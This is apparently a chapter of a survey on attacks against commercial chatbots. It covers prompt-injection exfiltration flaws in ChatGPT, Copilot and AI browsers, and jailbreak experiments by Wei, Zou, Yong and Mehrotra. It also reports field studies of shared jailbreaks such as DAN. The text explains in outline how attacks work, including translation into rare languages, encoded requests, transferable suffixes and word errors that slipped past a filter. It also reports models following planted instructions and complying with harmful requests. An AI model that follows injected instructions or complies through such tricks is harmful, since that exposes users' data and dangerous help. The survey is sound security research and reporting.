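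In June OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting meant to stop prompt injections from sending data out of ChatGPT. Check Point got around it through a feature that displays web pages inside a conversation. ChatGPT isolated these previews from the rest of the app, but a preview could open a pop-up window outside the isolated area. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that attackers could have stolen chats this way, and that in the desktop app the victim didn't have to click anything. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September, and the details appeared on 5 November. A week earlier, the firm Parameter Labs had described a different flaw in the same component. It let an attacker take over the account of anyone who opened a shared conversation and clicked its preview once.

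Varonis, a data-security company, has reported several flaws in Microsoft's Copilot products. Its *SearchLeak* (2026), published on 15 June, describes an attack in which the victim clicks a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The link contains a search query that Copilot treats as instructions, so it searches the victim's mailbox and puts what it finds into an image address. Microsoft's filter would have made the image harmless, but it acted only after the answer was complete, when the browser had already requested the image. The attacker could obtain login codes, emails, meeting details and company files.

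Dolev Taler, who found SearchLeak, had earlier used the same kind of link in Reprompt, an attack on the consumer version of Copilot. A third Varonis finding, CoSnitch, also affected consumer Copilot and exposed data from other services that users had connected to it. Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)* dates the report of the flaw to December 2025 and the fix to 18 August 2026.

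| Finder and flaw | Product | When the developer learned of it | When the developer fixed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehberger, image route and memory | ChatGPT | April 2023 (images), June 2024 (full attack) | September 2024 (Mac app) |
| Wiz, open database | DeepSeek | No date published | "Promptly", by 29 January 2025 |
| Aim Labs, EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | May 2025 |
| Varonis, Reprompt | Copilot Personal | August 2025 | January 2026 |
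| Varonis, CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 |
| Check Point, hidden channel | ChatGPT | No date published | 20 February 2026 |
| Varonis, SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Before 4 June 2026 | By 15 June 2026 |
| Check Point, Lockdown Mode | ChatGPT | Before 18 September 2026 | 18 September 2026 |

Microsoft took more than the customary 90 days to fix EchoLeak, Reprompt and CoSnitch, even though it runs Copilot on its own servers and users had nothing to install. OpenAI fixed Rehberger's full attack in about three months, but it had already left the image route open in some of its apps for more than a year. Half of the table's rows lack a precise starting date, so the table does not establish a typical repair time.

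On 30 June 2026 the security firm LayerX described an attack on six AI browsing products, including OpenAI's Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. 文少 (2026) explains in *ChatGPT、Anthropic等六款AI浏览器被曝安全漏洞，用户面临隐私泄露风险* that a malicious web page posed as a puzzle game that rewarded wrong answers. Once the AI accepted these rules, the page could lead it to reveal the user's login details. LayerX had notified the companies between October 2025 and January 2026. OpenAI fixed its browser, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and Anthropic attempted a fix that failed when LayerX tested it.

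### Jailbreak reports on new models

Two days after Wiz described DeepSeek's database, Cisco and researchers from the University of Pennsylvania published a test of the R1 model itself. The testing cost less than $50. The team chose 50 prompts at random from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and used an automated method to turn them into jailbreaks. R1 complied with all 50. In the published comparison, the attacks succeeded 96% of the time against Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 86% against GPT-4o, 64% against Gemini 1.5 Pro, 36% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 26% against OpenAI's o1-preview.

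This is much better evidence than a screenshot, because it includes a sample size and other models for comparison. With 50 successes in 50 attempts, R1's true failure rate on similar prompts was very probably above 94%. The middle of the ranking is less certain. A rate of 26% means 13 successes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 40%. The five-prompt gap between o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could easily be chance.

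Cisco's team used software to detect refusals and had people verify the jailbreaks. A model fails this test when it complies with a harmful request, even if its answer would not help anyone do harm. A model that readily gives unworkable advice on making a weapon has weak safeguards, but it may be less dangerous than one that usually refuses and occasionally gives advice that works.

GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, and two start-ups announced results within about a day. One of them, NeuralTrust, steered the model through a story over several messages until it gave instructions for an incendiary weapon. Its report relied on one example, so it showed that the method could succeed but not how often. Adversa's post on GPT-4 two years earlier had the same limitation.

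SPLX, which sells automated testing of AI systems, tested GPT-5 with more than 1,000 attack prompts. GPT-5 scored 11% without a system prompt and 55% with a strengthened one, whereas the older GPT-4o scored 97% with a strengthened one. The 11% score attracted the most attention but is the least relevant to ordinary use, because ChatGPT runs with a system prompt. The score also covered "business alignment", which includes keeping to the tasks a company has set. A model without a system prompt has been given no such tasks, so it will do badly.

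The comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4o under strengthened instructions is more informative, because it suggests that a newer model may need new instructions before it is as safe as its predecessor in a company's product. But the scores depend on SPLX's choice of attacks and grading rules, and a firm that chose different ones could rank the models in the opposite order.

### What the firms gain

A security company that wants to test a bank's computers normally needs the bank's permission and often a contract. Anyone with an account can use a chatbot, so a firm can choose the most famous one and start testing at once. A jailbreak test can be cheap, and Cisco's cost less than $50. Finding a product flaw can take far more work, such as the three months Aim spent on Copilot.

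Security firms get more publicity when they publish just after a model's release, because reporters are already writing about the model and have few independent tests to cite. Wiz and Cisco both published on DeepSeek in the week when it dominated the news. Aim Security had no model release to coincide with, so it paired its EchoLeak findings with the launch of a new division, Aim Labs. It gave *Fortune* the story in advance, and on the day of publication it announced the division in a press release that presented EchoLeak as the division's breakthrough.

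Many of the reports promote a product. Ravia's account of EchoLeak ends by recommending guardrails that Aim had developed from the findings. Varonis ends its report on SearchLeak by inviting readers to schedule a demonstration. After its ChatGPT discovery, Check Point argued that AI "requires an independent security layer on top", a type of product it sells. Dark Reading's *Researchers Detail Zero-Click Copilot Exploit 'EchoLeak'* (2025) states in its opening lines that Aim sells AI security tools, a precaution that other outlets could copy.

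Critics argue that these incentives inflate the findings, and wording such as Aim's "first" gives them some support. But a flaw's severity can be unclear even without a sales motive. SearchLeak was labelled "critical", but its CVSS score was 6.5, which counts as medium. Varonis mentioned only the label. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* found that both ratings came from Microsoft, which uses its own scale for the label. The score was lower because the victim had to click a link.

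The firms can reply that others can check a report of exposed data, such as the report that a DeepSeek database had no password. DeepSeek closed that database, and Microsoft assigned CVE numbers to EchoLeak, SearchLeak and CoSnitch and changed its products. A developer has little reason to confirm an embarrassing flaw that does not exist. Microsoft explained in its CoSnitch advisory that it had issued the number purely for transparency, since users did not need to do anything.

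This reply works well for showing that a flaw existed, but much less well for claims about how serious it was, how many people it endangered or whether the finder's product would have stopped it. Whether a flaw gets a CVE number also depends on the developer's habits. The ChatGPT flaws that Check Point reported were just as real, even though they are known mainly from the firm's own descriptions and OpenAI's repairs.

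Developers' replies do least to confirm jailbreak reports, because developers seldom announce that they have fixed a jailbreak and most jailbreaks never receive a CVE number. The best substitute is to repeat the test. DeepSeek released R1's weights publicly, so other researchers can run tests like Cisco's on exactly the same model indefinitely. OpenAI could change GPT-5 at any time, so a later failure to reproduce NeuralTrust's result would not show that the original result was wrong.

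### The missing failures

Case reports mention some failed attempts. Wiz looked through a list of harmless addresses before it found the open database. Aim first tried to get data out of Copilot through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, but that required the victim to accept an invitation. Check Point tried to reach the internet directly from ChatGPT's isolated environment and failed. All of these attempts were part of projects that eventually succeeded. If Aim's three months of work had produced nothing, the firm would have had no CVE number to announce and no story for *Fortune*, and other companies' customers would never have learned that Copilot had withstood the attempt.

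The number of published flaws is therefore a poor measure of how safe a product is. Copilot appears in the table four times, partly because one company, Varonis, kept testing it. After Varonis found that a technique worked on the consumer version, it tried the same technique on the business version. This is a sensible way to find flaws, but it makes the published ones a biased sample. A rival assistant with no published flaws might be safer, or it might only be less tested.

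The reports also don't cover attackers who succeeded and told nobody. Microsoft found no evidence that criminals had used EchoLeak or SearchLeak, but its records might not have shown it, because both attacks sent stolen data through Microsoft's own services, where it could look like normal traffic.

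## Controlled experiments: researchers test live chatbots

A researcher who sends a chatbot 50 harmful requests, with and without a jailbreak, can report the refusals as well as the harmful answers, while a security firm that fails to break a chatbot has nothing to announce. In 2023 several university groups, a start-up and a non-profit ran experiments on GPT-4 and its rivals. Some of them tested tricks that jailbreakers had posted that spring and counted how often each one worked. Developers have since replaced all the commercial models tested, so the 2023 success rates do not describe today's chatbots, though the explanations for why safeguards fail are less dated.

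### Planted instructions on Bing Chat

The earliest of these papers, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023), introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for the type of attack in the CV example. It demonstrated the attack on several systems but gives no success rates. The first version appeared in February 2023, and a later revision added tests on GPT-4.

The team built mock assistants on OpenAI's models and gave them simulated tools for searching the web, reading email and storing notes. In one test, an assistant fetched new instructions from the attacker's server and began answering its user in a pirate's accent. To test the real Bing Chat, the researchers hid instructions in web pages on their own computers, where other people's chatbots could not find them. One page made Bing Chat deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize.

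Microsoft was already filtering what users typed. Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user entered a jailbreak, but it followed similar instructions when they came from a web page.

Greshake and colleagues left measuring success rates to later research, because each conversation depends on what the user says next. They reported that their attacks often worked on the first draft, and they kept the spelling mistakes to show how little effort this took. They also found that planted text could influence GitHub Copilot, an assistant for programmers, in small examples but was much less effective in larger programs. The team disclosed the attacks to OpenAI and Microsoft and published its prompts in full.

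The researchers had no access to ChatGPT's plugins or Microsoft 365 Copilot, so they could only predict that such products would be vulnerable. That May, Rehberger extracted an email through a plugin, and Aim Labs had an attack on Copilot by January 2025. One of the mock assistants also reinfected itself by reading its notes from an earlier conversation, and Rehberger later achieved the same result with ChatGPT's real memory. The mock assistants were evidently realistic, but developers could not judge from the paper how often an attack would succeed.

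### Why safety training fails

In July 2023 three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, offered two explanations for jailbreaks and used them to design new jailbreaks. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) calls the first "competing objectives". Developers train a chatbot to follow instructions and continue text naturally, but also to refuse certain requests, and these aims can conflict.

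Suppose a publisher trains its chatbot never to reveal the murderer in a new detective novel. A reader asks for the name and demands an enthusiastic answer with no apologies. The model follows the demand about tone because it is harmless. Refusals rarely follow an enthusiastic opening in the text the model learned from, so the most likely continuation is now the murderer's name. The request has set two of the model's training goals, following instructions and predicting likely text, against the third, keeping the name secret. Wei and colleagues think that DAN, the famous role-play jailbreak, worked in much the same way.

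They called the second explanation "mismatched generalization". A model learns its general abilities from a wide range of text, but its safety training covers a much narrower range. If the publisher's staff wrote all their training examples in English, a reader might get the murderer's name by asking in Latin. The model learned Latin from the web, but nobody trained it to withhold the name in that language.

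Wei and colleagues took 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red teaming and sent them to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 using 30 methods, a few of which were controls. When asked plainly, GPT-4 complied with one request and Claude with none. The best combination of techniques succeeded on 94% of the requests with GPT-4, and a slightly different one succeeded on 84% with Claude. Every request succeeded with at least one attack on GPT-4 and at least one on Claude.

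To check whether they had tailored their attacks to the 32 requests used to design them, the researchers prepared another 317 requests, which none of the authors saw until they had finished collecting data. The top success rates on these were 93% for GPT-4 and 89% for Claude, so tailoring does not explain the first results.

The controls are more informative about the cause. In one attack, the researchers gave GPT-4 rules against using common refusal phrases, and it complied with eight of the 32 requests. When they reversed the rules, it complied with none. In another attack, they told it to start its answer with a friendly opening, which worked on seven requests, compared with two when the opening was a plain greeting. The first difference is unlikely to be due to chance, though the second could be. Both differences point towards competing objectives as the cause.

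The best evidence for the second explanation comes from requests written in a computer encoding that people cannot easily read. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually failed to understand them and complied with only 3%. GPT-4 could decode them and complied with 34%, so its greater capability had created a new weakness. Wei and colleagues concluded that safeguards must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a weaker classifier cannot flag a message it cannot decode.

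Claude v1.3 shows the limits of training a chatbot against one known type of attack. It refused nearly all the role-play jailbreaks, including a popular one from Albert's website that worked on 75% of requests with GPT-4. But it also refused a harmless request that the researchers put inside the same role-play, and other types of attack still worked.

The team told OpenAI and Anthropic about its preliminary results, coordinated with them before publishing, and withheld the wording of its strongest attacks. Both companies kept their models' weights private, so the team could confirm its explanations only indirectly. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the two explanations together as a prominent hypothesis. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new support for the second explanation, using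 combinations of techniques that models can resist one at a time. A developer who tests a fix against each known trick separately can therefore miss failures that occur when an attacker combines them.

### Languages that safety training missed

*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* reports a real experiment much like the Latin example. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), three researchers at Brown University, tested whether GPT-4's safety training carried over to languages with little text online. They took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection, and used Google Translate to put them into 12 languages. They sent the translations to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, translated the answers back and judged them by hand.

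GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of the requests in English, 53% in Zulu and 43% in Scots Gaelic. It complied with 79% of the requests in at least one of four languages that are rare in training data. The researchers also tested two other groups of four languages, which gave an attacker the same number of attempts. The group that included Ukrainian and Thai reached 22%, and the group that included Arabic and Italian reached 11%. The difference therefore came mainly from the languages, not the number of attempts.

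About two-thirds of the answers in Hmong and Guarani were neither a refusal nor a relevant reply, and GPT-4 sometimes just identified the language or translated the request. Even the harmful answers tended to be less detailed than those from a role-play jailbreak in English. The researchers used machine translation throughout, so they could not tell how much of the confusion it caused.

Yong and colleagues told OpenAI before publishing but still disclosed the method, arguing that anyone with a translation service could have discovered it. They also warned that the nearly 1.2 billion speakers of such languages could use chatbots with only limited safety filters. A Zulu speaker could get past GPT-4's filters without meaning to, by asking a dangerous question in their own language.

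### Attacks that transfer between models

In July 2023 another group, led from Carnegie Mellon University, automated the search for jailbreaks. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used open models, whose weights anyone can download. Their software searched for a string of text that, when added to many different harmful requests, made these models likely to comply. Most of the strings looked like gibberish. The group then tested the strings on closed models, whose weights it could not see.

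The researchers tested 388 requests that they had not used in the search for the strings, taken from AdvBench, which they had compiled for the paper. GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of the plain requests, and at least one of the strings worked for 86.6%. The corresponding figures were 8.0% and 46.9% for GPT-4, zero and 47.9% for the first Claude model, and zero and 66.0% for Google's PaLM 2. Claude 2 was the most resistant, with zero and 2.1%. The paper's text gives higher figures for GPT-4, including 53.6%, but its full results table supports 46.9%. The PaLM 2 figure is not quite comparable with the others because the researchers gave that model eight chances to comply with each request.

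The New York Times' *Researchers Poke Holes in Safety Controls of ChatGPT and Other Chatbots* (2023) reported that the researchers were surprised when attacks developed on open models worked on closed ones. Somesh Jha, a computer security professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who also worked at Google, called the paper "a game changer" for the industry, according to a clipping on the university's website.

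Keeping a model's weights secret had seemed to offer some protection, because an attacker had to experiment through an account that the developer could monitor and close. If attacks transfer between models, the attacker can experiment on a private computer first, then send the chatbot only a few strings that have a good chance of working. One discovery can also affect several companies, so Zou and colleagues shared their preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing.

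The researchers expected the published examples to stop working soon, but they saw no clear way to remove the underlying weakness. A developer can block a particular string in minutes, but the search software can then produce another.

Later tests support both expectations. In *Tree of Attacks* (2023), Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues tested GPT-4's June version with 50 prompts that Zou's method had produced on Vicuna, an open model. None worked. This may be because OpenAI had updated GPT-4 or because strings without natural meaning transfer poorly. Poor transfer cannot fully explain the result, because a single string from Zou's group had worked on about a third of requests with the March version. Mehrotra and colleagues still found jailbreaks for 90% of the requests on the same June version by using a different type of automated search.

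Their jailbreaks could also keep working on a developer's next model. Of 42 that worked on GPT-4 Turbo, 34 worked on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Only six of them worked on Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, and none worked on Meta's Llama 2. Finders therefore have good reason to retest old jailbreaks on the same developer's next model, but cannot assume that they will work on a competitor's.

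Zou and colleagues suspected that transfer depends on how similar two models are. Vicuna's makers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which would explain why strings from Vicuna worked well on GPT-3.5 but badly on Claude 2. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) provides better evidence for this. It compares models' internal representations, the patterns of numbers that a model computes as it reads a text, and finds that jailbreaks transfer more often between models with similar patterns. The researchers also trained a copy of a target model using only the target's harmless answers, and attacks built on the copy then transferred better to the target. Developers cannot prevent this kind of copying by making their models refuse harmful requests.

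Researchers can now partly predict whether a jailbreak will transfer between related models. *One Leak Away* (2025) examines models adapted from the same public model. In tests on the Llama 2 family, the researchers used the original model's internal patterns to predict whether a jailbreak would work on an adapted version, with about 75% accuracy. Such predictions could help a developer decide what to test first, but they are too unreliable to replace testing.

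### Automated search by a security start-up

The 90% result came from a collaboration between Yale University and Robust Intelligence, a start-up that sold protection for AI systems. Zou's method needed a model's weights and produced gibberish that a filter could easily spot. Mehrotra and colleagues wanted software that could find jailbreaks in ordinary language with only a customer's access. They used one language model to write and revise the attacks and another to judge them.

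The researchers tested the new method on 50 harmful requests and compared it with an earlier automated method. On GPT-4, the new method succeeded on 90% of requests, using about 29 attempts per request, compared with 60% and about 40 attempts for the earlier one. In a later revision of the paper, the new method succeeded on 94% of requests with GPT-4o and 60% with Claude 3 Opus, where it took about 116 attempts per request. The researchers did not report how often the models complied with plain requests, so the results compare the two attacks but don't measure how much either one increased compliance.

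They also tested a defence by putting Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, behind each model to replace harmful answers with a refusal. GPT-4's figure fell only from 90% to 84%, and Claude 3 Opus's from 60% to 44%. GPT-4's drop amounts to three of the 50 requests and could easily be chance. Llama Guard was a small model, and a stronger classifier might have stopped more attacks.

GPT-4 did the main grading, and the researchers estimated that it counted a failed attack as a success 13% of the time. Such errors could be serious in an automated search, because the software stops as soon as the grader reports a success. If each failed attempt had an independent 13% chance of being misgraded, ten failed attempts would produce at least one false success about 75% of the time (1 − 0.87^10 ≈ 0.75).

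The results for Llama 2 suggest that the problem was much smaller. The software averaged 66 attempts per request but recorded a success for only 4% of requests. If the grader had made independent errors 13% of the time, the software would have recorded a success for nearly every request. The grader probably recognised plain refusals easily and made most of its mistakes on borderline answers. The researchers also graded answers by hand, without knowing which method had produced them, and got broadly similar results.

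Mehrotra and colleagues reported their findings to the organisations concerned. Robust Intelligence (2023) announced the method on 5 December and advertised that it could produce hundreds of harmful responses "in mere minutes". In the conference version of the paper, Mehrotra and colleagues from the firm gave their affiliation as Robust Intelligence at Cisco, which published the test of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. *TRAP* (2026) combines this kind of search with reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its own attempts.

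### Retraining GPT-4 through its own interface

Late in 2023 FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, examined features that OpenAI had built for programmers. One let customers fine-tune GPT-4, or train it further on their own examples, for instance to teach it a company's house style. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it can weaken the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, found that fine-tuning GPT-4 on as few as 15 harmful examples or 100 harmless ones could remove its core safeguards. The harmful examples are easier to guard against because OpenAI can screen the files that customers upload, whereas a file of harmless examples contains nothing to flag.

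The team compared GPT-4's answers before and after fine-tuning and used GPT-4 as the grader, which carried the same risk of error as in the Yale study. It also tested a feature that lets GPT-4 operate a programmer's other software and another that lets it search uploaded documents. Instructions planted in a document could control the model's answers, as instructions in Greshake's web pages had done with Bing Chat.

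OpenAI gave the researchers credits to use the models. Pelrine and colleagues do not say in the main text of their paper whether they told the company about the flaws before publishing.

FAR.AI has continued to test new models and tell their developers what it finds. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, it reports that its tests of GPT-5 and another disclosure led OpenAI and Google to make fixes to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same post announces more than $30 million in new funding, so the group had a reason to emphasise its influence. But the group concedes that many of the problems it finds still have no technical solution.

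### Reading the success rates

The 2023 figures are all percentages of harmful requests, so they look comparable. In the table, "one attack" is the best result from a single version of each study's own method, and "any of several" is the percentage of requests for which at least one version or attempt worked.

| Study | Model | Requests | Plain request | One attack | Any of several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
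| Wei and colleagues | GPT-4 | 32 | 3% | 94% | 100% |
| Wei and colleagues | Claude v1.3 | 32 | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| Zou and colleagues | GPT-4, March version | 388 | 8% | 35% | 47% |
| Zou and colleagues | Claude 2 | 388 | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Yong and colleagues | GPT-4, June version | 520 | 1% | 53% | 79% |
| Mehrotra and colleagues | GPT-4, June version | 50 | Not reported | Not reported | 90% |

The final column is closer to what a determined attacker could achieve, and the "one attack" column is closer to what someone could achieve by copying a single prompt from a website. Readers can't use either column to rank the four methods, because the studies used different requests, chatbot versions and graders.

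Using a fixed set of requests allows a fair comparison within a single study. Yong and colleagues sent the same 520 requests in every language, so the difference in results between Zulu and Italian cannot come from easier requests. A public set becomes somewhat less useful over time, because a developer can train a model to refuse the requests in it without making the model much safer in general.

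Closed models can also change while researchers are testing them. Wei and colleagues collected their data for each model within six days to limit this. Yong and colleagues chose a named version of GPT-4 and repeated several of Wei's attacks on it. Encoded requests had worked 34% of the time in Wei's test but only 0.2% of the time in Yong's. The success rate of the dictated opening fell from 22% to 2.5%. The two studies used different requests, but drops this large suggest that OpenAI had trained the model against these attacks, as Yong and colleagues suspected.

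The popular role-play prompt from Albert's website worked better. It was already among the site's top prompts in April 2023, yet it still worked on 56% of Yong's requests with the June version of GPT-4. Developers evidently do not always fix a jailbreak quickly, even when they could learn about it from a public page without a private report.

Automated tests can also underestimate what a person can do. One member of Zou's group spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all of them then worked. The group's strings alone had almost always failed on Claude 2, but the group got a harmful answer from it by preparing the conversation by hand before using one of them. Claude 2's 2% therefore measures its resistance to one automated method.

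Grading, by contrast, can inflate the figures. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* warns that weaker automated graders greatly overstate how often attacks transfer. People can grade more carefully, but the work is slow: Wei's team labelled more than 5,000 answers by hand.

As in Cisco's test of R1, an answer did not have to be useful to count as a success. Wei and colleagues accepted any relevant answer without checking whether it was correct, though they thought many looked accurate. One of their milder requests was for the tools needed to cut down a stop sign, and a chatbot that recommended a saw would fail the test without telling a vandal anything new.

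## Field studies of jailbreakers and the prompts they share

The university experiments of 2023 mostly tested attacks that the researchers had designed or chosen themselves. One popular prompt from Albert's website, Jailbreak Chat, still worked on more than half of the requests put to GPT-4's June version. Other researchers collected the prompts that jailbreakers were sharing and interviewed some of the people who wrote them to find out whether prompts typically kept working that long.

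### A year of shared prompts

For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues gathered 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from three Reddit forums, six servers on the chat service Discord, three prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. The researchers counted 1,405 as jailbreaks, usually because users had tagged them as jailbreaks or posted them somewhere devoted to jailbreaking.

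Many of these jailbreaks were near copies of each other. To group them, the team measured how many small edits it would take to turn each prompt into each of the others. They linked any two with a similarity score above 0.5, then ran an algorithm that finds densely linked groups. This gave 131 clusters, about 91% of which had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small clusters involved two accounts and lasted 42 days, while the 11 larger ones involved 24 accounts and lasted 208 days.

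Shen and colleagues suggest that people copy and adapt jailbreaks that work, while weak ones soon disappear. That is plausible, but larger clusters would last longer even if their prompts worked no better. For example, if people posted on random dates during a year, the average gap would be about 122 days between two posts and about 342 days between the first and last of 30 posts.

The cluster containing DAN starts on 8 January 2023. Press accounts date DAN to December 2022, so the collection missed the first weeks of the best-known jailbreak. Other starting dates in the data may be late too.

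Most of the larger clusters began on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. One, which the researchers named "Anarchy", took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. Its posters had asked other members not to spread it to public platforms, to avoid detection.

From September 2023 the websites supplied more than three-quarters of the jailbreaks, mainly FlowGPT, where users publish and tag prompts. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) relabelled jailbreaks from this collection to keep only universal ones, which a user can combine with any harmful request. They started with 2,674 entries and removed 1,036 from FlowGPT, mostly long role-play stories meant to produce explicit content. Only about a third of the entries were universal jailbreaks. Their starting set was larger than Shen's 1,405, so the proportion may not be exactly the same in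 Shen's set, but part of the growth on FlowGPT probably came from people who wanted sexual fiction rather than help with malware or weapons.

### How well the shared prompts worked

Shen and colleagues combined five prompts from each of the 11 larger clusters with 390 questions and gave each combination to six models five times. This produced 107,250 answers from each model. GPT-4 had written the questions, which covered 13 kinds of use that OpenAI's policy prohibited.

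| Model | Plain question | Average jailbreak | Most effective jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, March version | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4, March version | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM (Zhipu AI) | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Dolly (Databricks) | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |
| Vicuna (LMSYS) | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |

The high figures for plain questions come largely from topics such as legal advice and political campaigning, which OpenAI's policy restricted but its models usually helped with. On questions about illegal activity, GPT-4 answered 1% when asked plainly, 54% with an average jailbreak and 100% with the most effective one. The overall averages therefore understate how much a jailbreak changed GPT-4's behaviour on the most serious requests.

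A jailbreak could also make a model less helpful. GPT-3.5 wrote campaign emails when asked plainly, but declined when given one sexual role-play prompt because the character it was playing had no interest in emails. Piet and colleagues removed single-purpose prompts of this kind.

ChatGLM, one of the six models tested, graded the answers. Its grades matched those of human graders on about 90% of a sample of 400, so the near-perfect scores in the last column are less exact than they look.

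FlowGPT asked users to name the model each prompt was for, and they named GPT-3.5 for 90% of jailbreaks and GPT-4 for fewer than 3%. But the average success rate was the same on both models. The researchers also tried 129 prompts from the smaller clusters on GPT-3.5. These succeeded 64% of the time on average, and 16 of them succeeded more than 95% of the time. A jailbreak that hardly anyone copied could work about as well as a famous one, so a developer who studied only the famous ones would miss some effective jailbreaks.

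### Successive versions of DAN

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, tested 78 prompts collected from Jailbreak Chat by 27 April 2023. They combined each prompt with 40 questions and ran each combination five times on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The 31,200 queries cost $402.21. They checked by hand whether the answers broke OpenAI's rules. Nearly all the prompts (97%) used some form of pretending, such as role-play or an imaginary experiment.

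Four of the prompts were versions of DAN. Version 5.0 succeeded in 93 of 200 attempts, version 7.0 in 196, version 8.6 in 197 and version 9.0 in all 200. Ten of the 40 questions were about political campaigning or government decisions, and the models answered those every time, which gave each version 50 successes. The gap is wider without those questions, with DAN 5.0 succeeding in 43 of 150 attempts, or 29%, and DAN 9.0 in all 150.

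Liu and colleagues think the difference arose because OpenAI had learned to recognise the older versions. DAN 5.0 may also have been a weaker prompt from the start. They tested all four versions in the same study, so their results cannot separate these explanations. Doing so would require testing each version when it was new and again some months later. The dates in the paper don't help much either, because three of the four versions share a creation date, 25 February, which is probably when somebody uploaded them to the site.

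The paper's table lists overall failure rates of 87.2% for GPT-3.5 and about 74.6% for GPT-4, though its text gives 87.2% as GPT-4's rate. Outside the two topics where the models always complied, jailbreaks succeeded 83% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 66% on GPT-4.

Even the lower figure makes GPT-4 look much easier to jailbreak than it did in Albert's own test in March, when only seven of the roughly 70 jailbreaks on the same site worked well on it. Albert was looking for prompts that could get help with something like building a weapon, whereas Liu and colleagues counted any answer that broke the rules. Users of the site had also had six weeks to add prompts written with GPT-4 in mind.

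### Votes as a measure of success

Visitors to Jailbreak Chat could vote a prompt up if it worked and down if it failed, and could change their vote later. The site listed prompts by upvotes minus downvotes. Piet and colleagues recovered these counts from 188 copies of the site that the Internet Archive saved between 26 February and 27 December 2023. After removing prompts that needed several messages or had no place for the user's own request, they had 76 jailbreaks to follow.

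The archive had saved several copies on some days and none on others, so the researchers filled the gaps by assuming that votes changed at a steady rate between one copy and the next. They then used the votes to simulate which jailbreaks people might have tried each day. They assumed that a novice picks a jailbreak with a probability proportional to its net votes:

*p*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ / (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₘ)

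Here *v*ᵢ is the net votes for jailbreak *i*, and the rule excludes prompts with a negative count. An experienced user applies the same rule to how fast the votes are growing. Suppose three jailbreaks have 600, 300 and 100 net votes. The novice picks the first 60% of the time. If the first is gaining five votes a day, the second 20 and the third none, the experienced user picks the second 80% of the time.

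The simulation drew ten jailbreaks a day, half by each rule, for a total of 3,000. These draws are a reasonable guess at which jailbreaks people used, but nobody observed actual use. The researchers also treated the day a jailbreak received the most net votes as its first day and ignored everything before that, so their data can't show how long a new jailbreak took to catch on.

Votes are useful because they come from many people who tried a prompt for their own purposes, which no laboratory test can offer. But they accumulate, so they are a poor guide to whether a jailbreak still works. A prompt that earned 500 votes in March and stopped working in June stays near the top unless hundreds of people come back to vote it down. Its high position also brings it more visitors, and so more votes.

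Net votes also hide disagreement. A prompt with 100 upvotes and 90 downvotes has the same score as one with 10 upvotes and no downvotes, though the first fails for nearly half of its voters. Voters may disagree because they wanted different things, such as swearing or a recipe for drugs, or because they used different models.

Shen and colleagues report that the site stopped updating after May 2023, while Piet and colleagues describe jailbreaks appearing there throughout the year. If the site did stop updating in May, people voting in the autumn were only comparing old prompts with each other.

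### How long a published jailbreak lasts

Shen and colleagues found five prompts that succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest had been online for over 240 days. The researchers measured its success on versions of the models that OpenAI had frozen in March 2023, so the finding does not show that the prompt worked throughout those eight months.

In their tests, prompts from the larger clusters succeeded 69% of the time on the 1 March version of GPT-3.5, 67% on the 13 June version and only 10% on the 6 November version. This suggests that a jailbreak already circulating in March worked for at least three and a half months and usually for no more than about eight.

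Plain questions succeeded about 41% of the time throughout, so OpenAI had not simply made the model refuse more. The November version wouldn't answer even a simple sum inside one of the old jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that reacted to the jailbreak text itself. They could easily get around it by introducing errors into about 5% of the words, which raised the success rate of the best of the old prompts on the November version from 48% to 78%. Three prompts from the smaller clusters still worked more than 80% of the time unchanged.

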